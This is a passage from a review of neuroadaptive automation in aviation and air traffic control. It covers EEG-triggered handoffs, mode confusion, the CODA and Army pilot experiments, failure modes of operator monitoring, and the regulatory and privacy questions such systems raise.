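Researchers divided 18 students into three groups of six. The first group did a tracking task for two half-hour sessions while the screen showed their engagement on a scale from 1 to 6, and they tried to keep it at 3 or 4. In the second session they also had to guess their level whenever they heard a tone, and all of them learned to guess correctly 70% of the time. The second group got the same training with false readings, and the third practised without feedback. A week later, everyone did the task for 30 minutes without feedback while a system adjusted it based on their EEG. The system switched to a harder version of the task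 when engagement was very low and turned on automation when it was very high.

| Group | Tracking error | Error in the 30 seconds after a switch | Workload rating | Number of switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real feedback | 2.0 | 9.9 | 38 | 19 |
| False feedback | 7.8 | 16.9 | 59 | 40.5 |
| No feedback | 6.6 | 15.4 | 67 | 40.3 |

The trained group did much better on every measure. They also coped better just after a switch, which is the closest any of these experiments came to training takeover skill. However, during training their screen had shown their true tracking error as well as their engagement. Seeing that error may have improved their tracking, with the brain signal adding little. The three groups did equally well in a five-minute warm-up before the test, which counts against this explanation, but with six people in each group a real difference would be easy to miss.

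The fuel and gauge tasks, which ran automatically, failed once, 22 minutes into the final session. The failure could also have tested oversight, but the memorandum does not report whether anyone noticed it.

Stephens, Dehais and colleagues point out in *Biocybernetic Adaptation Strategies* that operators may learn to control their signals without meaning to, just by working with an adaptive system for long enough. Designers would have to allow for this, since a reading that once indicated a lapse might come to indicate something else.

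Stephens and colleagues also describe using the signals only in training. A classifier estimates a crew member's attention during a simulated flight, and the instructor sees the estimates as gauges beside a video of the session. In the debrief, the instructor can point out when the person seemed to fix on one thing and ignore the rest. The idea comes from hypoxia training, in which pilots learn to recognise their own symptoms of low oxygen. One practical advantage over a loop in the cockpit is that a classifier error leads to a mistaken comment from an instructor rather than an unnecessary handoff in flight. But Stephens and colleagues give no evidence that crews fly better after such debriefs.

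Other researchers used the brain signal to set the difficulty of the training. In *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System*, van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 pilots from the Royal Netherlands Air Force, most of them beginners. The pilots flew two-minute exercises in virtual reality at five levels of difficulty, from clear weather to heavy fog with a false horizon. After each exercise, a classifier labeled their workload high or low based on their EEG. The next exercise was one level easier if their workload had been high and one level harder if it had been low. For comparison, each pilot also flew a fixed sequence from the easiest level to the hardest.

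Making the work easier when workload is high can leave operators with too little practice at difficult tasks. This rule makes more sense in a simulator, where the fog can come back as soon as the pilot is ready for it. At work, the machine may handle a storm that the operator won't see again for a year.

The adaptive sequence made no significant difference to flying performance, workload or engagement. The pilots preferred it after the researchers told them which sequence was which, but that may partly reflect the appeal of a system that responds to one's brain. Each sequence had only five short exercises, so the difficulty could change only four times, which was too few for much adaptation. Performance during training is also a poor measure of learning, since easier exercises can improve the score while teaching less. Van Weelden and colleagues did not retest the pilots later, so their experiment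 can't show which sequence taught them more.

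## Who should decide when control changes hands, and what should the operator be shown?

Even a skilled and alert operator can miss an automation failure if they are mistaken about who is doing the task. Aviation researchers call this mode confusion. The operator believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another, and so misjudges what it is doing and what it will do next.

French investigators considered confusion about the autopilot's mode a likely factor in the 1992 crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The crew may have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode where the same digits set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, which is far steeper.

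Moving whole tasks between person and machine creates more chances for this kind of mistake. If the software hands back the job of spacing two aircraft and the controller thinks the software is still doing it, nobody is spacing them. The aircraft may receive conflicting instructions if the controller thinks the job is theirs while the software is doing it. When a person and a machine share four tasks that either can do, there are 16 possible ways to divide them (2 × 2 × 2 × 2).

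People who are wrong about who currently controls what can't oversee the machine, however closely they watch it. A pilot who wrongly believes they are steering will blame the wind for the autopilot's errors, and won't think of taking over because they believe they already have control.

This was one reason why the designers of CODA, an experimental European assistant for air traffic controllers, gave it only three modes. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*. In Manual mode, CODA only monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, it suggests taking over a routine task and waits for the controller's approval. In Proactive-Strong, it starts to take over the task, notifies the controller and allows a short time for a veto. CODA chooses between the modes based on traffic, the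 number of pending tasks and, if a reliable reading is available, an estimate of the controller's mental state from EEG and other signals.

### Why a brain trigger is hard to predict

Operators are less likely to lose track of a change they expected. If the software takes over whenever a sector contains more than 15 aircraft, the controller can count the aircraft and prepare. If it takes over when an EEG index rises above 6.4, the controller has no similar warning, because people can't feel their own index and may never have seen the baseline that the threshold depends on.

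Timing is also a problem. Controllers who reviewed CODA wanted to see mode changes five or six minutes ahead, because they plan their traffic about that far in advance. One said that three minutes "becomes uncomfortable". Flight plans allow traffic forecasts over several minutes, but the EEG loops described earlier respond to the last 20 to 40 seconds of brain activity. CODA's rules include both a current and a predicted mental state, but Veyrié and colleagues leave testing those predictions to other papers.

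De Greef and Arciszewski write in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* that the delay starts in the body, which reacts only after workload has risen. They also point out that a high reading may come from someone who is coping well by trying harder. That person would have no reason to expect help.

Operators might learn to predict their own readings. In the training experiment described in the previous section, students who saw their engagement level on screen learned to guess it fairly well. But monitoring their own mental state is an extra task for operators that competes with watching the traffic. Veyrié and colleagues advise against frequent feedback on mental state partly because it could encourage such self-monitoring.

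### The case for each side

Supporters of adaptive automation argue that deciding when to automate is itself work. Operators who need help have to notice that they need it, choose which task to give up and operate the switch. De Greef and Arciszewski think an overloaded person would very likely neglect this extra task. Bailey and colleagues found that people who did their own switching reported a higher workload, which fits this view. Drowsy operators may have an even harder time, because they need some alertness to notice that they are becoming less alert.

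Supporters of adaptable automation want the operator to decide when control changes hands. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed that people should delegate to automation much as they would to a capable subordinate, setting the goal and the limits and leaving the details to the machine. Gloria Calhoun of the US Air Force Research Laboratory also favours the adaptable approach. People who make a change themselves know that it happened and why, which protects them from mode confusion. It also seems fair that whoever answers for the result should decide how the work is done.

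People also differ in how much help they need. *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2018) notes that motivation, emotion and preferences affect how well people work with automation, and that more automation does not always reduce workload. A system has to learn these things about an operator, who may already know some of them.

Experiments comparing the two approaches have not shown either to be clearly better. In one, 36 people trained for three hours on a simulated, highly automated industrial process and then ran it for four hours, partly in loud noise. The level of automation changed in response to events for one group and to performance for another, while the third group changed it themselves. None of the groups did clearly better, but the people who chose for themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident, while the performance trigger tended to leave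 people more tired and anxious.

In a related experiment, 60 people set the level of automation freely, when prompted, or when the system forced them to choose. All three methods reduced the harm from noise, partly because people chose higher levels of automation. This is evidence against the idea that people under stress choose badly, although working in noise is much less disabling than being overwhelmed or half asleep.

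De Greef and Arciszewski report a clearer benefit for adaptive help. They tested eight members of the Dutch navy who monitored ships and aircraft around a simulated warship. In busy scenarios, the participants performed better with a system that took over some of the work than with one that did not, while their workload and trust were about the same. This shows that help was better than no help, but not that the system judged when to help better than the officers would have. *Teaming with Technology*, which combines results from many studies, finds that adaptive automation reduces workload and moderately improves performance, and that people's trust is healthier when they can see the changes and quickly override them.

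None of the individual experiments used a brain signal as the trigger. To settle the dispute for neuroadaptive systems, researchers would need to overload people or keep them up all night, let them choose their own handoffs in one session and use their EEG to trigger handoffs in another, and then count how many automation failures they caught in each. Bailey and colleagues came closest, but their students were not drowsy and, as far as anyone measured, not overwhelmed.

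The argument also conflates noticing that a handoff might help with approving it. An overloaded operator may be bad at noticing but still able to approve, in which case the system could suggest the handoff and leave the decision to the operator.

### Twenty-four Army pilots

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested this arrangement at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Twenty-four Army pilots, averaging about 2,590 flying hours, did four ten-minute sessions on the laboratory's version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. The system could take over any of the battery's four tasks (tracking, lights, radio calls and fuel). It performed about as well as a novice, scoring roughly 80%, so automating everything was not always the best choice.

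In two of the sessions, the pilot decided when to hand off tasks. A switch on the screen turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back. In the other two, the system moved the tasks itself and the pilot could not refuse or reverse the change. The researchers combined each kind of handoff with two displays. One showed only the switches, and the other added a panel with the pilot's estimated workload and the thresholds at which the system would act. The second display also let the pilot adjust some of the system's rules.

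The trigger was a workload score from a computer model, not a signal from the brain or body. The model scored each of 192 possible combinations of task states, and the system acted on the scores for the past ten seconds and the next five. It could look ahead because it had the script of the session. The pilots wore a heart monitor and an eye tracker followed their gaze, but the researchers used these only to measure the results. They built the system this way to avoid turning noisy body signals into decisions, which they describe as technically infeasible at present.

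The averages that Vogl and colleagues report support only part of their conclusions. They conclude that the explanatory panel raised workload (p = .002), that voluntary handoffs preserved comprehension (p < .001) and improved trust calibration (p = .002), and that the panel combined with forced handoffs did worst.

| Measure | Basic display, forced | Basic display, voluntary | Explanatory panel, forced | Explanatory panel, voluntary |
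|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for watching lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Score for radio calls | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Perception questions | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension questions | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection questions | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

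(The researchers print the performance scores with a minus sign, so that a higher number always means more workload. The table leaves the sign out, so higher scores are better.)

The claim that the panel raised workload is the hardest to accept. The pilots' own ratings hardly differed between the displays. Only two of the ten workload measures, multitasking efficiency and light-watching, differed significantly, and the averages for both were better with the panel. The p-value of .002 comes from a statistical combination of all ten measures, which can show that the displays had different effects without showing which was more demanding. Unless the table is mislabelled, the experiment gives no good reason to think explanations made the work harder.

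The results for awareness are similar. Pilots answered far more projection questions (about what comes next) correctly with the panel, although Vogl and colleagues write that the basic display improved projection. On a simple average of the three kinds of question, pilots scored 0.65 in both conditions with the panel, and 0.57 and 0.51 in the two with the basic display. In the supposedly worst condition, they scored lowest on comprehension but highest on perception and projection.

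The finding about voluntary handoffs and comprehension is much stronger. Pilots averaged about 0.84 on comprehension questions when they made the decision and 0.64 when the system did, and they did better with voluntary handoffs on both displays. One question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which is the closest the experiment came to testing mode confusion. Pilots may have found that question easier partly because they accepted fewer handoffs than the system would have forced on them, and so had fewer to remember. They also handled radio calls much better, averaging 69 with voluntary handoffs and 44 with forced ones, but they did slightly worse on perception questions when handoffs were voluntary.

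The questionnaires showed no significant difference in trust between voluntary and forced handoffs. The evidence for a difference came mainly from eye tracking, which showed that pilots spent less time looking at automated tasks when handoffs were voluntary. For the fuel task, the share was 12 to 14% with voluntary handoffs and 18 to 33% with forced ones. Vogl and colleagues interpret less looking as better-calibrated trust. But the automation was wrong about a fifth of the time, so the pilots had good reason to keep looking, and the same figures could indicate complacency. To test calibration, the researchers would have had to vary the automation's reliability and see whether the pilots' checking changed with it.

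They recommend voluntary handoffs and the basic display as the default for Army aircraft, with explanations mainly for training or on request. The evidence reasonably supports voluntary handoffs but not the basic display as the default. In an earlier review from the same laboratory, Vogl and colleagues advised designers to explain the system's decisions clearly, especially during handoffs, and this experiment is not strong enough to justify abandoning that advice.

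It is also uncertain how much of this applies to neuroadaptive automation. The pilots could probably guess when the system would act, because it acted when several tasks became demanding at once. A system triggered by brain signals would give them fewer clues, so forced handoffs might be even more confusing.

### Asking first, or acting unless stopped

When a system has to ask for consent, the operator keeps full authority and is almost certain to know about each change. This makes it easier to notice and understand what the automation does next. The weakness is that the system can't help in time if the operator is too busy to answer.

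Frequent requests would make this worse. If the NASA loop had asked before each switch, it would have interrupted the operator more than 250 times an hour. People would soon approve every request without reading it, and would no longer be exercising their authority. The air traffic system of Di Flumeri and colleagues could change its level of automation only every five minutes, so it would make at most 12 requests an hour.

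With a veto, silence counts as agreement, so an operator who is too busy to respond still gets help. However, the system is most likely to act when the operator is least able to object. CODA first gave controllers five seconds to veto, which they called "much too short". One said that 10 seconds would be better and 15 "even better". But a longer veto period delays the help. With a 20-second EEG average and a 15-second veto, a sudden overload could last for more than half a minute before the software acted.

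Controllers suggested easing this trade-off by letting them take a task back at any time until CODA starts to carry it out, and Veyrié and colleagues adopted the idea. Once CODA has started, the controller can still take charge of the task but has to correct any mistake through normal procedures.

How the software should treat silence from the controller depends on whether it is taking over a task or handing one back. If it offers to take over a routine task and the controller doesn't reply, going ahead is often reasonable. Handing a task back without a reply could leave nobody doing it, and an operator whose vigilance has dropped is quite likely not to reply. The software should therefore keep a task until the controller explicitly accepts it. Pilots already follow a similar rule with each other, in which the one taking the controls says so aloud before the other lets go.

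CODA's published rules don't fully protect against this. When the mental-state reading becomes unreliable, CODA sensibly needs approval to take tasks, but it also moves down a mode. A loose electrode during a traffic peak could then leave the controller with less help just when they need it. It would be safer to stop CODA from taking new tasks but let it continue its current ones unless the controller agrees to take them back.

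### Limits and minimum times

Operators and their employers can also decide in advance which tasks the automation may ever take over. CODA, for example, may handle only routine support tasks. It may suggest a small speed change to keep traffic flowing, but the controller must decide on the same change if its purpose is to keep two aircraft apart. CODA also may not take over tasks for any flight in a suspected conflict.

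Such limits make the system more predictable, let people decide while they are rested, and leave operators fewer possible arrangements to keep track of. However, they don't help anyone notice an error within the permitted tasks, and they depend on the software recognising the situation. Controllers told the CODA team that the same task can be routine or critical depending on the traffic. A controller may also delay an instruction on purpose to keep the order of arrivals open. The software could treat this as a forgotten task and spoil the plan by taking it over.

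De Greef and Arciszewski set limits of another kind, based on events outside the operator. If the crew has not identified an approaching aircraft by the time it reaches a certain distance from the ship, the system steps in. The crew can know this distance in advance and see the aircraft approaching it. The system also makes its own assessment of every ship and aircraft, even when a person is responsible for it, and signals when the two assessments differ. The signal directly helps the crew notice that they or the machine may have missed something, and either possibility is worth checking.

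A minimum time between switches gives the operator time to work out who is doing what before that changes again. CODA combines this with separate thresholds for adding and removing help, and usually waits longer before removing it. Waiting improves the operator's understanding but can keep the system from quickly reversing a mistaken handoff. The minimum should therefore apply only to switches the system makes. An operator who sees the automation making an error has to be able to take over at once, even if the last switch was two seconds ago.

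### What to put on the screen

Controllers who reviewed CODA wanted to know what it was doing and what its task codes meant. One complained that "you cannot see what CODA is doing". They did not want continuous updates on their own mental state, and one thought that a single word, "FATIGUE", would be enough, with the details available on request. They suggested putting a symbol on the radar screen beside anything CODA had changed. They also worried about wasted effort ("You don't want to lose time by checking").

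Veyrié and colleagues turned these comments into five questions the display should answer: what changed, which flight or task it affects, why it changed now, what happens next and what the controller can do about it. CODA shows short answers automatically when a task is about to be reassigned and keeps fuller explanations in a separate panel.

These design ideas are useful, but they come from a small group of eight experienced controllers, all instructors at the French civil aviation school, who took part across three workshops. Only two of them reviewed the final version. The study did not measure whether the display helped anyone notice an error or avoid mode confusion.

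Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested whether people benefit from choosing how much explanation they get. Greater transparency made people more accurate in deciding when to rely on automation, but letting them choose the amount worked no better than a fixed setting. Explanation on demand may still save screen space and attention, but there is less reason to expect operators to ask for it when they need it most. An operator with mode confusion, for example, doesn't know they are confused and so has no reason to ask for an explanation.

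The display should therefore always show who has each task and how to take it back, but explain why control changed only when the operator asks. These explanations are more useful when they describe the work rather than the operator's state. A controller can check "eight aircraft will enter from the north in four minutes" against the radar and disagree if it is wrong. "Your engagement is low" explains why the system acted, but the controller can't check it or use it to judge whether the system should have acted.

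### When the operator can't answer

A pilot who has passed out can't consent to a handoff or veto it. The F-16 ground-collision system described earlier is the clearest case for a forced handoff. The 2024 Army review predicts that automation able to step in quickly for a compromised pilot would save lives and aircraft. The paper on the 2026 experiment generally favors letting pilots decide, but it makes an exception for emergencies if the system clearly justifies the takeover and gives the pilot a quick way to retake control.

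The F-16 system doesn't need to diagnose the pilot before taking control, because the approaching ground and the lack of a response are enough. An EEG could give an earlier warning, but the system shouldn't take control from someone on that evidence alone. If the readings suggest that a controller is asleep, it would be better for the system to ask for a simple response and call a supervisor if none comes. Controllers in the CODA workshops suggested alerting the supervisor to overload or fatigue. Alerting a supervisor is probably better than giving the software more authority in a control room, where a colleague may be able to take over within a minute or so. When a pilot is flying alone, the automation may have to keep the aircraft level and away from the ground until the pilot responds.

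Deciding what to do is much harder when operators can answer but may be too tired or overloaded to judge well. Suppose a controller's EEG indicates overload and the system offers to take over spacing arrivals. The controller refuses because one aircraft is not following its instructions and the software hasn't noticed. That aircraft is the reason for both the high workload and the refusal. A system that treated the refusal as a symptom of overload would take the task away from the only person who had seen the problem. A refusal should therefore stand unless there is other evidence of danger, such as two aircraft getting too close while the controller does nothing.

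After a forced takeover, somebody has to decide when the operator is fit to resume control. A pilot who has just regained consciousness may grab the controls while still confused, so there is an argument for requiring a short test first. But serious incapacity is much rarer than inattention, so even a detector that seldom raises a false alarm could take control mostly from pilots who were fit. The test would then mostly delay pilots who should never have lost control.

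## Who checks the system that monitors the operator?

A neuroadaptive workplace contains two automated systems that can fail. The first does the work, such as spacing aircraft, and the operator supervises it. The second monitors the operator, using a detector that estimates the operator's state and a rule that triggers a handoff based on that estimate. Operators can't easily supervise this second system, because they can't feel their own engagement index and are least able to check the detector when they are tired or overloaded. Other people therefore have to do most of the checking, much of it before the shift starts.

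### How the loop can fail

The most obvious failure is a lost signal, which can happen when an electrode works loose or a nearby transmitter masks the brain's activity. Rutten, Roelen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, a review for EASA by the Dutch and German aerospace centres, that electromagnetic fields tend to interfere with EEG equipment. Software can recognise a flat or very noisy channel fairly easily, but a frozen one is harder to detect. If the recorder crashes and keeps sending its last good value, such as an index of 6.1, the operator will appear steadily attentive for the rest of the shift. Each reading therefore needs an expiry time, after which the system treats it as missing.

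When the signal is missing, the loop should alert the operator that it has stopped and leave task assignments unchanged, as suggested earlier for CODA. *Neuro-Secure Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (Samso Pericon, 2026) proposes something similar for pilots who supervise uncrewed aircraft. After a signal failure, that system would log the event and return control only when the operator explicitly confirms.

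A drifting signal is more dangerous than a missing one because it still looks usable. The invented operator from earlier has a baseline of 6.0 and a lower limit of 5.6. If a slow change at the electrodes adds 0.5 to every reading by the third hour, a lapse that would have read 5.4 now reads 5.9, and the system does nothing. If the change goes the other way, an ordinary 6.0 reads 5.5, and the system starts giving an attentive operator work for no reason. A baseline that followed recent readings would correct for the electrodes but, like the adaptive thresholds described earlier, could hide real fatigue. A safer design would limit how far the baseline may move. Once the baseline reached that limit, the system would only monitor until the operator had recalibrated it, perhaps during a break.

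The detector can also misread a good signal and take a task from someone who is alert. Designers can make this rarer by requiring stronger evidence, but then the system reacts later. Rutten and colleagues write that a pilot may have been asleep, or dead, for several minutes before an algorithm can reliably report it. The safe default is to let a brain reading prompt an offer of help, but not transfer a safety-critical task by itself. Samso Pericon likewise holds that data on an operator's mental state should never directly authorise a lethal or safety-critical action, and wants the system to check brain signals against gaze, behaviour and the situation.

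The proposed cross-check would suspend adaptation whenever the sensors conflict. If an EEG detector and an eye-tracking detector each have the 90% sensitivity and specificity of the earlier example, and their errors are independent, they disagree in 18% of readings (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). With three such detectors, at least one disagrees with the others in 27% of readings. A strict rule would switch the loop off so often that operators could not rely on it, so designers would probably have to make the system ignore brief disagreements.

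Operators may also learn to produce the reading that the system rewards. Under negative feedback, a high index relieves the operator of work. Because a clenched jaw can resemble engagement, a controller might be able to get a rest just by clenching their jaw. The earlier work on training suggests that people can also learn to shift their signals unintentionally. Railways have long had a version of this problem with the dead man's switch, which drivers must operate regularly to show that they are still capable. Rutten and colleagues report that drivers can learn to operate it automatically, making it less effective. In the 2003 Waterfall rail accident in Australia, a foot pedal stayed activated although the driver was incapacitated.

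A brain monitor needs a second test that doesn't depend on brain readings, such as an occasional question to the operator about the traffic. If an operator with excellent readings keeps answering incorrectly, the system should stop using the readings and prompt a recalibration.

Finally, an attacker could tamper with the loop by replaying a recording of an alert operator's EEG to hide a lapse, or by feeding in false signs of overload so that the software takes tasks away. Samso Pericon cites research on fake brain responses and on hidden "backdoors" in the models that classify EEG. He coins the term "cognitive denial of service" for attacks that overwhelm or manipulate the operator's side of the system instead of the aircraft. The proposed defences are to authenticate the signals, look for anomalies and fall back to a plain display of essential information.

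An attacker who only wants to deprive the operator of help could trigger this fallback by jamming the signal. The fallback therefore has to be a fixed division of work that the operator has practised and can sustain. An employer that cut staff because the loop makes each controller more productive would have no such fallback.

### Proposals for testing the loop

Developers have published several plans for finding these failures in advance. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues, 2025) proposes four increasingly realistic phases. Volunteers first play a simple computer game while wearing sensors. The researchers then move to a trainer that reproduces the core of the job, to a full simulator, and finally to tests at work. At each phase they drop measurements that prove irrelevant or duplicate easier ones, so that professionals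 eventually receive a small, comfortable set of sensors. One of the researchers has worked as a tower controller, and the plan allows for operators' limited patience with bulky prototypes.

The method is cheap, but researchers could discard useful sensors in the early phases. A volunteer learning a game works hard to follow a few aircraft, while an experienced controller may follow many with little effort, so a signal that looks useless in volunteers could matter in controllers. The researchers should therefore reintroduce some discarded measures when they first test professionals. The plan also covers monitoring in general, with heart rate, eye movements and skin conductance as its main examples. Grzeszczuk and colleagues report no trial of the whole sequence.

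Samso Pericon's plan, published in the proceedings of a Naval Postgraduate School symposium on military procurement, is also untested. The system would at first only monitor the operator. It would start adapting displays, alerts and some tasks only after its estimates had held up under movement, fatigue, stress and noise. Six "readiness gates" lead from laboratory feasibility to a final decision on adoption. The evidence at each gate would include how often the system adapts wrongly, how well operators override it and whether the fallback works.

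The most valuable part of the plan is a three-way comparison between an ordinary interface, a system that estimates workload without brain signals, and the full system. Most of the experiments since the 1990s lacked this comparison. If the brain signals add no measurable benefit over gaze or behaviour, the technology stays in research, training or monitoring. However, the gates have no pass marks, so a developer and a critic could disagree about whether the same rate of wrong adaptations was a pass. The plan would also suspend adaptation during safety-critical phases of a mission, which prevents a bad handoff in those phases but removes the help when overload is most likely.

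Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, try to prove that a control rule is safe before anyone uses it. They start with ACT-R, a computer simulation of human thinking that runs in steps of about 50 milliseconds. A learning algorithm repeatedly queries the simulation to build a much simpler model with a limited number of states. Another program then sets up a game between the automation and this modelled human, and searches for a strategy that avoids every unsafe state whatever the modelled human does. If none exists, the designers have to learn more about the human or give the automation different powers. For example, an alert alone might not be enough to keep an inattentive driver safe, but letting the automation brake as well might be.

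The researchers demonstrated this on a simplified driving scenario without brain signals, and had not yet applied the step that refines the human model after a failure. The guarantee holds only if people behave as modeled. To check a neuroadaptive loop, designers would also have to model the detector's mistakes, such as an "inattentive" reading from an alert operator. A proof that assumed correct readings would not cover most of the failures above.

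Rutten and colleagues suggest a standard for a narrower purpose: long flights on which one pilot sleeps during the cruise while the other flies alone. They argue that failures to detect the flying pilot's incapacitation should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a limit they derive from existing certification rules for aircraft systems.

The limit is easy to meet if regulators count only undetected medical incapacitations. Medical incapacitation occurs up to 0.45 times per million flight hours, or about once in 2.2 million, so even an aircraft with no detector would pass. The limit becomes strict if it also covers severe fatigue, as Rutten and colleagues recommend. In their survey of about 6,300 pilots, respondents had taken over from a subtly incapacitated colleague about once every 1,667 flight hours on average. At that rate, the detector could miss only one case in 60,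 which requires a sensitivity of about 98%. Respondents relied on memory and some gave extreme answers, so the true requirement is uncertain. The limit also doesn't restrict false alarms.

### What regulators require, and what is in use

European rules currently rely on the other pilot as the monitor. Airlines train crews to suspect incapacitation when, for example, a colleague fails to respond properly to two spoken communications. Pilots can be slow to notice the problem. In a 1971 simulation that Rutten and colleagues cite, they took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation. But the other pilot can also ask questions and take over the aircraft.

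EASA has studied whether technology could replace that colleague during cruise. It concluded that, with current cockpits, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", according to Flying's *EASA Pauses Single-Pilot Research*. EASA now plans to focus on better technology for two-pilot cockpits, and sees alertness and incapacitation monitoring as a possible basis for new ways of operating in the longer term. In *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) argue that suitable sensors and algorithms are either unavailable or not reliable enough. Ries Simons also worked on the 2024 review for EASA, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

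Rules for AI in aviation are still in draft. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026 and that the agency had yet to respond to them in September. The first proposal covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them, and a second will apply the general standards to particular parts of aviation. A draft guidance paper from June 2026 extends EASA's thinking to operations in which the human may be remote or absent.

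A neuroadaptive loop built with AI would probably belong to Level 2 of EASA's four levels, in which the AI makes decisions or acts under human oversight. It fits awkwardly there because it acts on the person who is supposed to oversee it. EASA also advises regulators to ask how an operator will detect data drift and declining performance after a system enters service, and both questions need good answers when the system is a brain monitor.

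No neuroadaptive system appears to be in routine operational use in aviation. The monitors already on sale track pilots' actions. Rutten and colleagues describe a Boeing system that displays the message "PILOT RESPONSE" when nobody has touched certain switches for a set time, and a Garmin system for single-pilot aircraft that can land the plane if the pilot stops interacting with it. Airbus was developing a similar monitor in the early 2000s, but a test on 28 flights suggested that pilots' inputs alone were not enough to detect fatigue. Research on brain signals continues. *Report on the methodology of Human factors countermeasures for HMI and UX* (2025), for example, comes from a project that uses EEG to measure stress and mental load in air traffic control. Outside aviation, companies sell EEG headbands that warn truck drivers and miners of fatigue. These alert the wearer without moving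 any task to a machine, so they are not neuroadaptive automation.

### Can an employee refuse?

Research participants can take the electrodes off and leave, but an employee who does so may lose a shift, a promotion or a job, so the employee's consent means much less. European data protection authorities take this view of workplace consent in general.

Rutten and colleagues warn that data protection law, medical confidentiality and pilots' refusal could together prevent any monitoring of vital signs. They read the law as allowing the use of individual medical data only for treatment or approved research. This reading seems too strict, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also permits some uses for occupational medicine and for important public interests set out in law. Legislators could therefore authorise safety monitoring, with limits, instead of relying on each pilot to sign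 a consent form.

In a survey by EASA (2025), aviation professionals rated their acceptance of AI at an average of 4.4 out of 7 across eight imagined uses, and about two-thirds rejected at least one. Privacy and accountability were among their main concerns. *Ethical Concerns of Aviation Professionals Towards AI-Based Systems* (2025) also examines eight scenarios, one of them the monitoring of physiological data. The average of 4.4 covers very different uses, so it is weak evidence of attitudes to brain monitoring in particular. In *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), the two pilots' associations ask for privacy protection and strong data governance, and want humans to keep full control and accountability.

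Operators also worry that employers will use monitoring data to evaluate and remove them. Grzeszczuk and colleagues acknowledge this fear and hope that transparency and gradual introduction will ease it. Firm limits on how the data is used would be more reassuring. Samso Pericon proposes limits on how long organisations keep the data, who can see it and its use in personnel decisions, partly because a hostile state could use it to learn when a crew is tired.

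Hiring and discipline are particularly poor uses for these signals. Most of the evidence consists of group averages, and in one experiment people with higher engagement readings mostly reacted more slowly. A recruiter who chose candidates with high readings might reject the better ones.

Using the monitor to discipline operators would also damage safety. Rutten and colleagues estimate that aeromedical examinations miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems, because pilots hide them for fear of losing their licences. A monitor that could end a career would give operators the same reason to avoid it or learn to fool it.

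Monitoring could also make operators less willing to override the machine. Suppose the system estimates that a controller is overloaded and offers to take over a task. If the controller refuses and two aircraft then come too close, the controller will be on record as having turned down help while rated unfit. If the controller accepts and the software makes the mistake, the blame is easier to share. The controller therefore has a career incentive to accept, even when refusing would be safer for the aircraft.

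None of the brain-driven experiments described so far tested this prediction. The closest evidence is the survey finding that some pilots avoid flying by hand because flight-data monitoring might flag their deviations. To test the prediction, researchers could plant errors in the software, tell half of a group of controllers that their managers will see the readings, and compare how often each half overrides the software. They should also count unnecessary overrides, since being watched might reduce those too.

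### The law on brain data at work

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 18, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives happiness, anger and shame as examples of emotions. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and mentions systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. A detector that estimates only whether a controller is drowsy therefore falls outside the ban and doesn't need the safety exception.

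The recital does not mention workload, engagement or stress. Workload and engagement seem closer to fatigue than to anger, but stress is harder to classify. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices, the safety exception is narrow and does not allow general monitoring of stress levels at work. An employer would have a much better case for using a stress reading to help prevent a collision within the next minute than for keeping a monthly chart of who was stressed.

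A system that escapes the ban can still fall under the Act's other rules. The high-risk uses in Annex III include AI that allocates tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. A loop that assigns work by brain activity might qualify, although brain activity is not clearly either behaviour or a trait. If it does, employers will have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it, from December 2027. A trained classifier probably meets the Act's definition of AI, while NASA's fixed formula and threshold may not, even though both use the same brain activity. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

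In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*. It warns against using neurotechnology at work to monitor productivity or profile employees, and calls for explicit consent and transparency. It is not binding, so a controller could not enforce it against an employer unless a government made it law.

By the end of 2025, Colorado, California, Montana, Connecticut and possibly other US states had extended their privacy laws to neural data. Much of this legislation protects customers of companies that sell brain-sensing devices. Colorado and Connecticut exclude people acting as employees, so their laws would do little for a pilot whose airline recorded EEG. California's law does cover employees of larger private businesses, who can ask what data the company holds and limit some uses of it, but the company generally doesn't need their consent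 first. The California law would not help most American air traffic controllers, because they work for the federal government.

### After an accident

Suppose a detector wrongly classifies an alert controller as overloaded. Software takes over the spacing of two aircraft and makes a mistake, the controller notices too late, and the aircraft collide. The controller was on duty but had lost the task because of a reading they could not check. The manufacturer can point out that every detector has a known error rate. The employer chose the system, and perhaps its thresholds and the number of staff on shift. EASA tells regulators to ask who remains responsible when automation is advanced, but does not answer the question.

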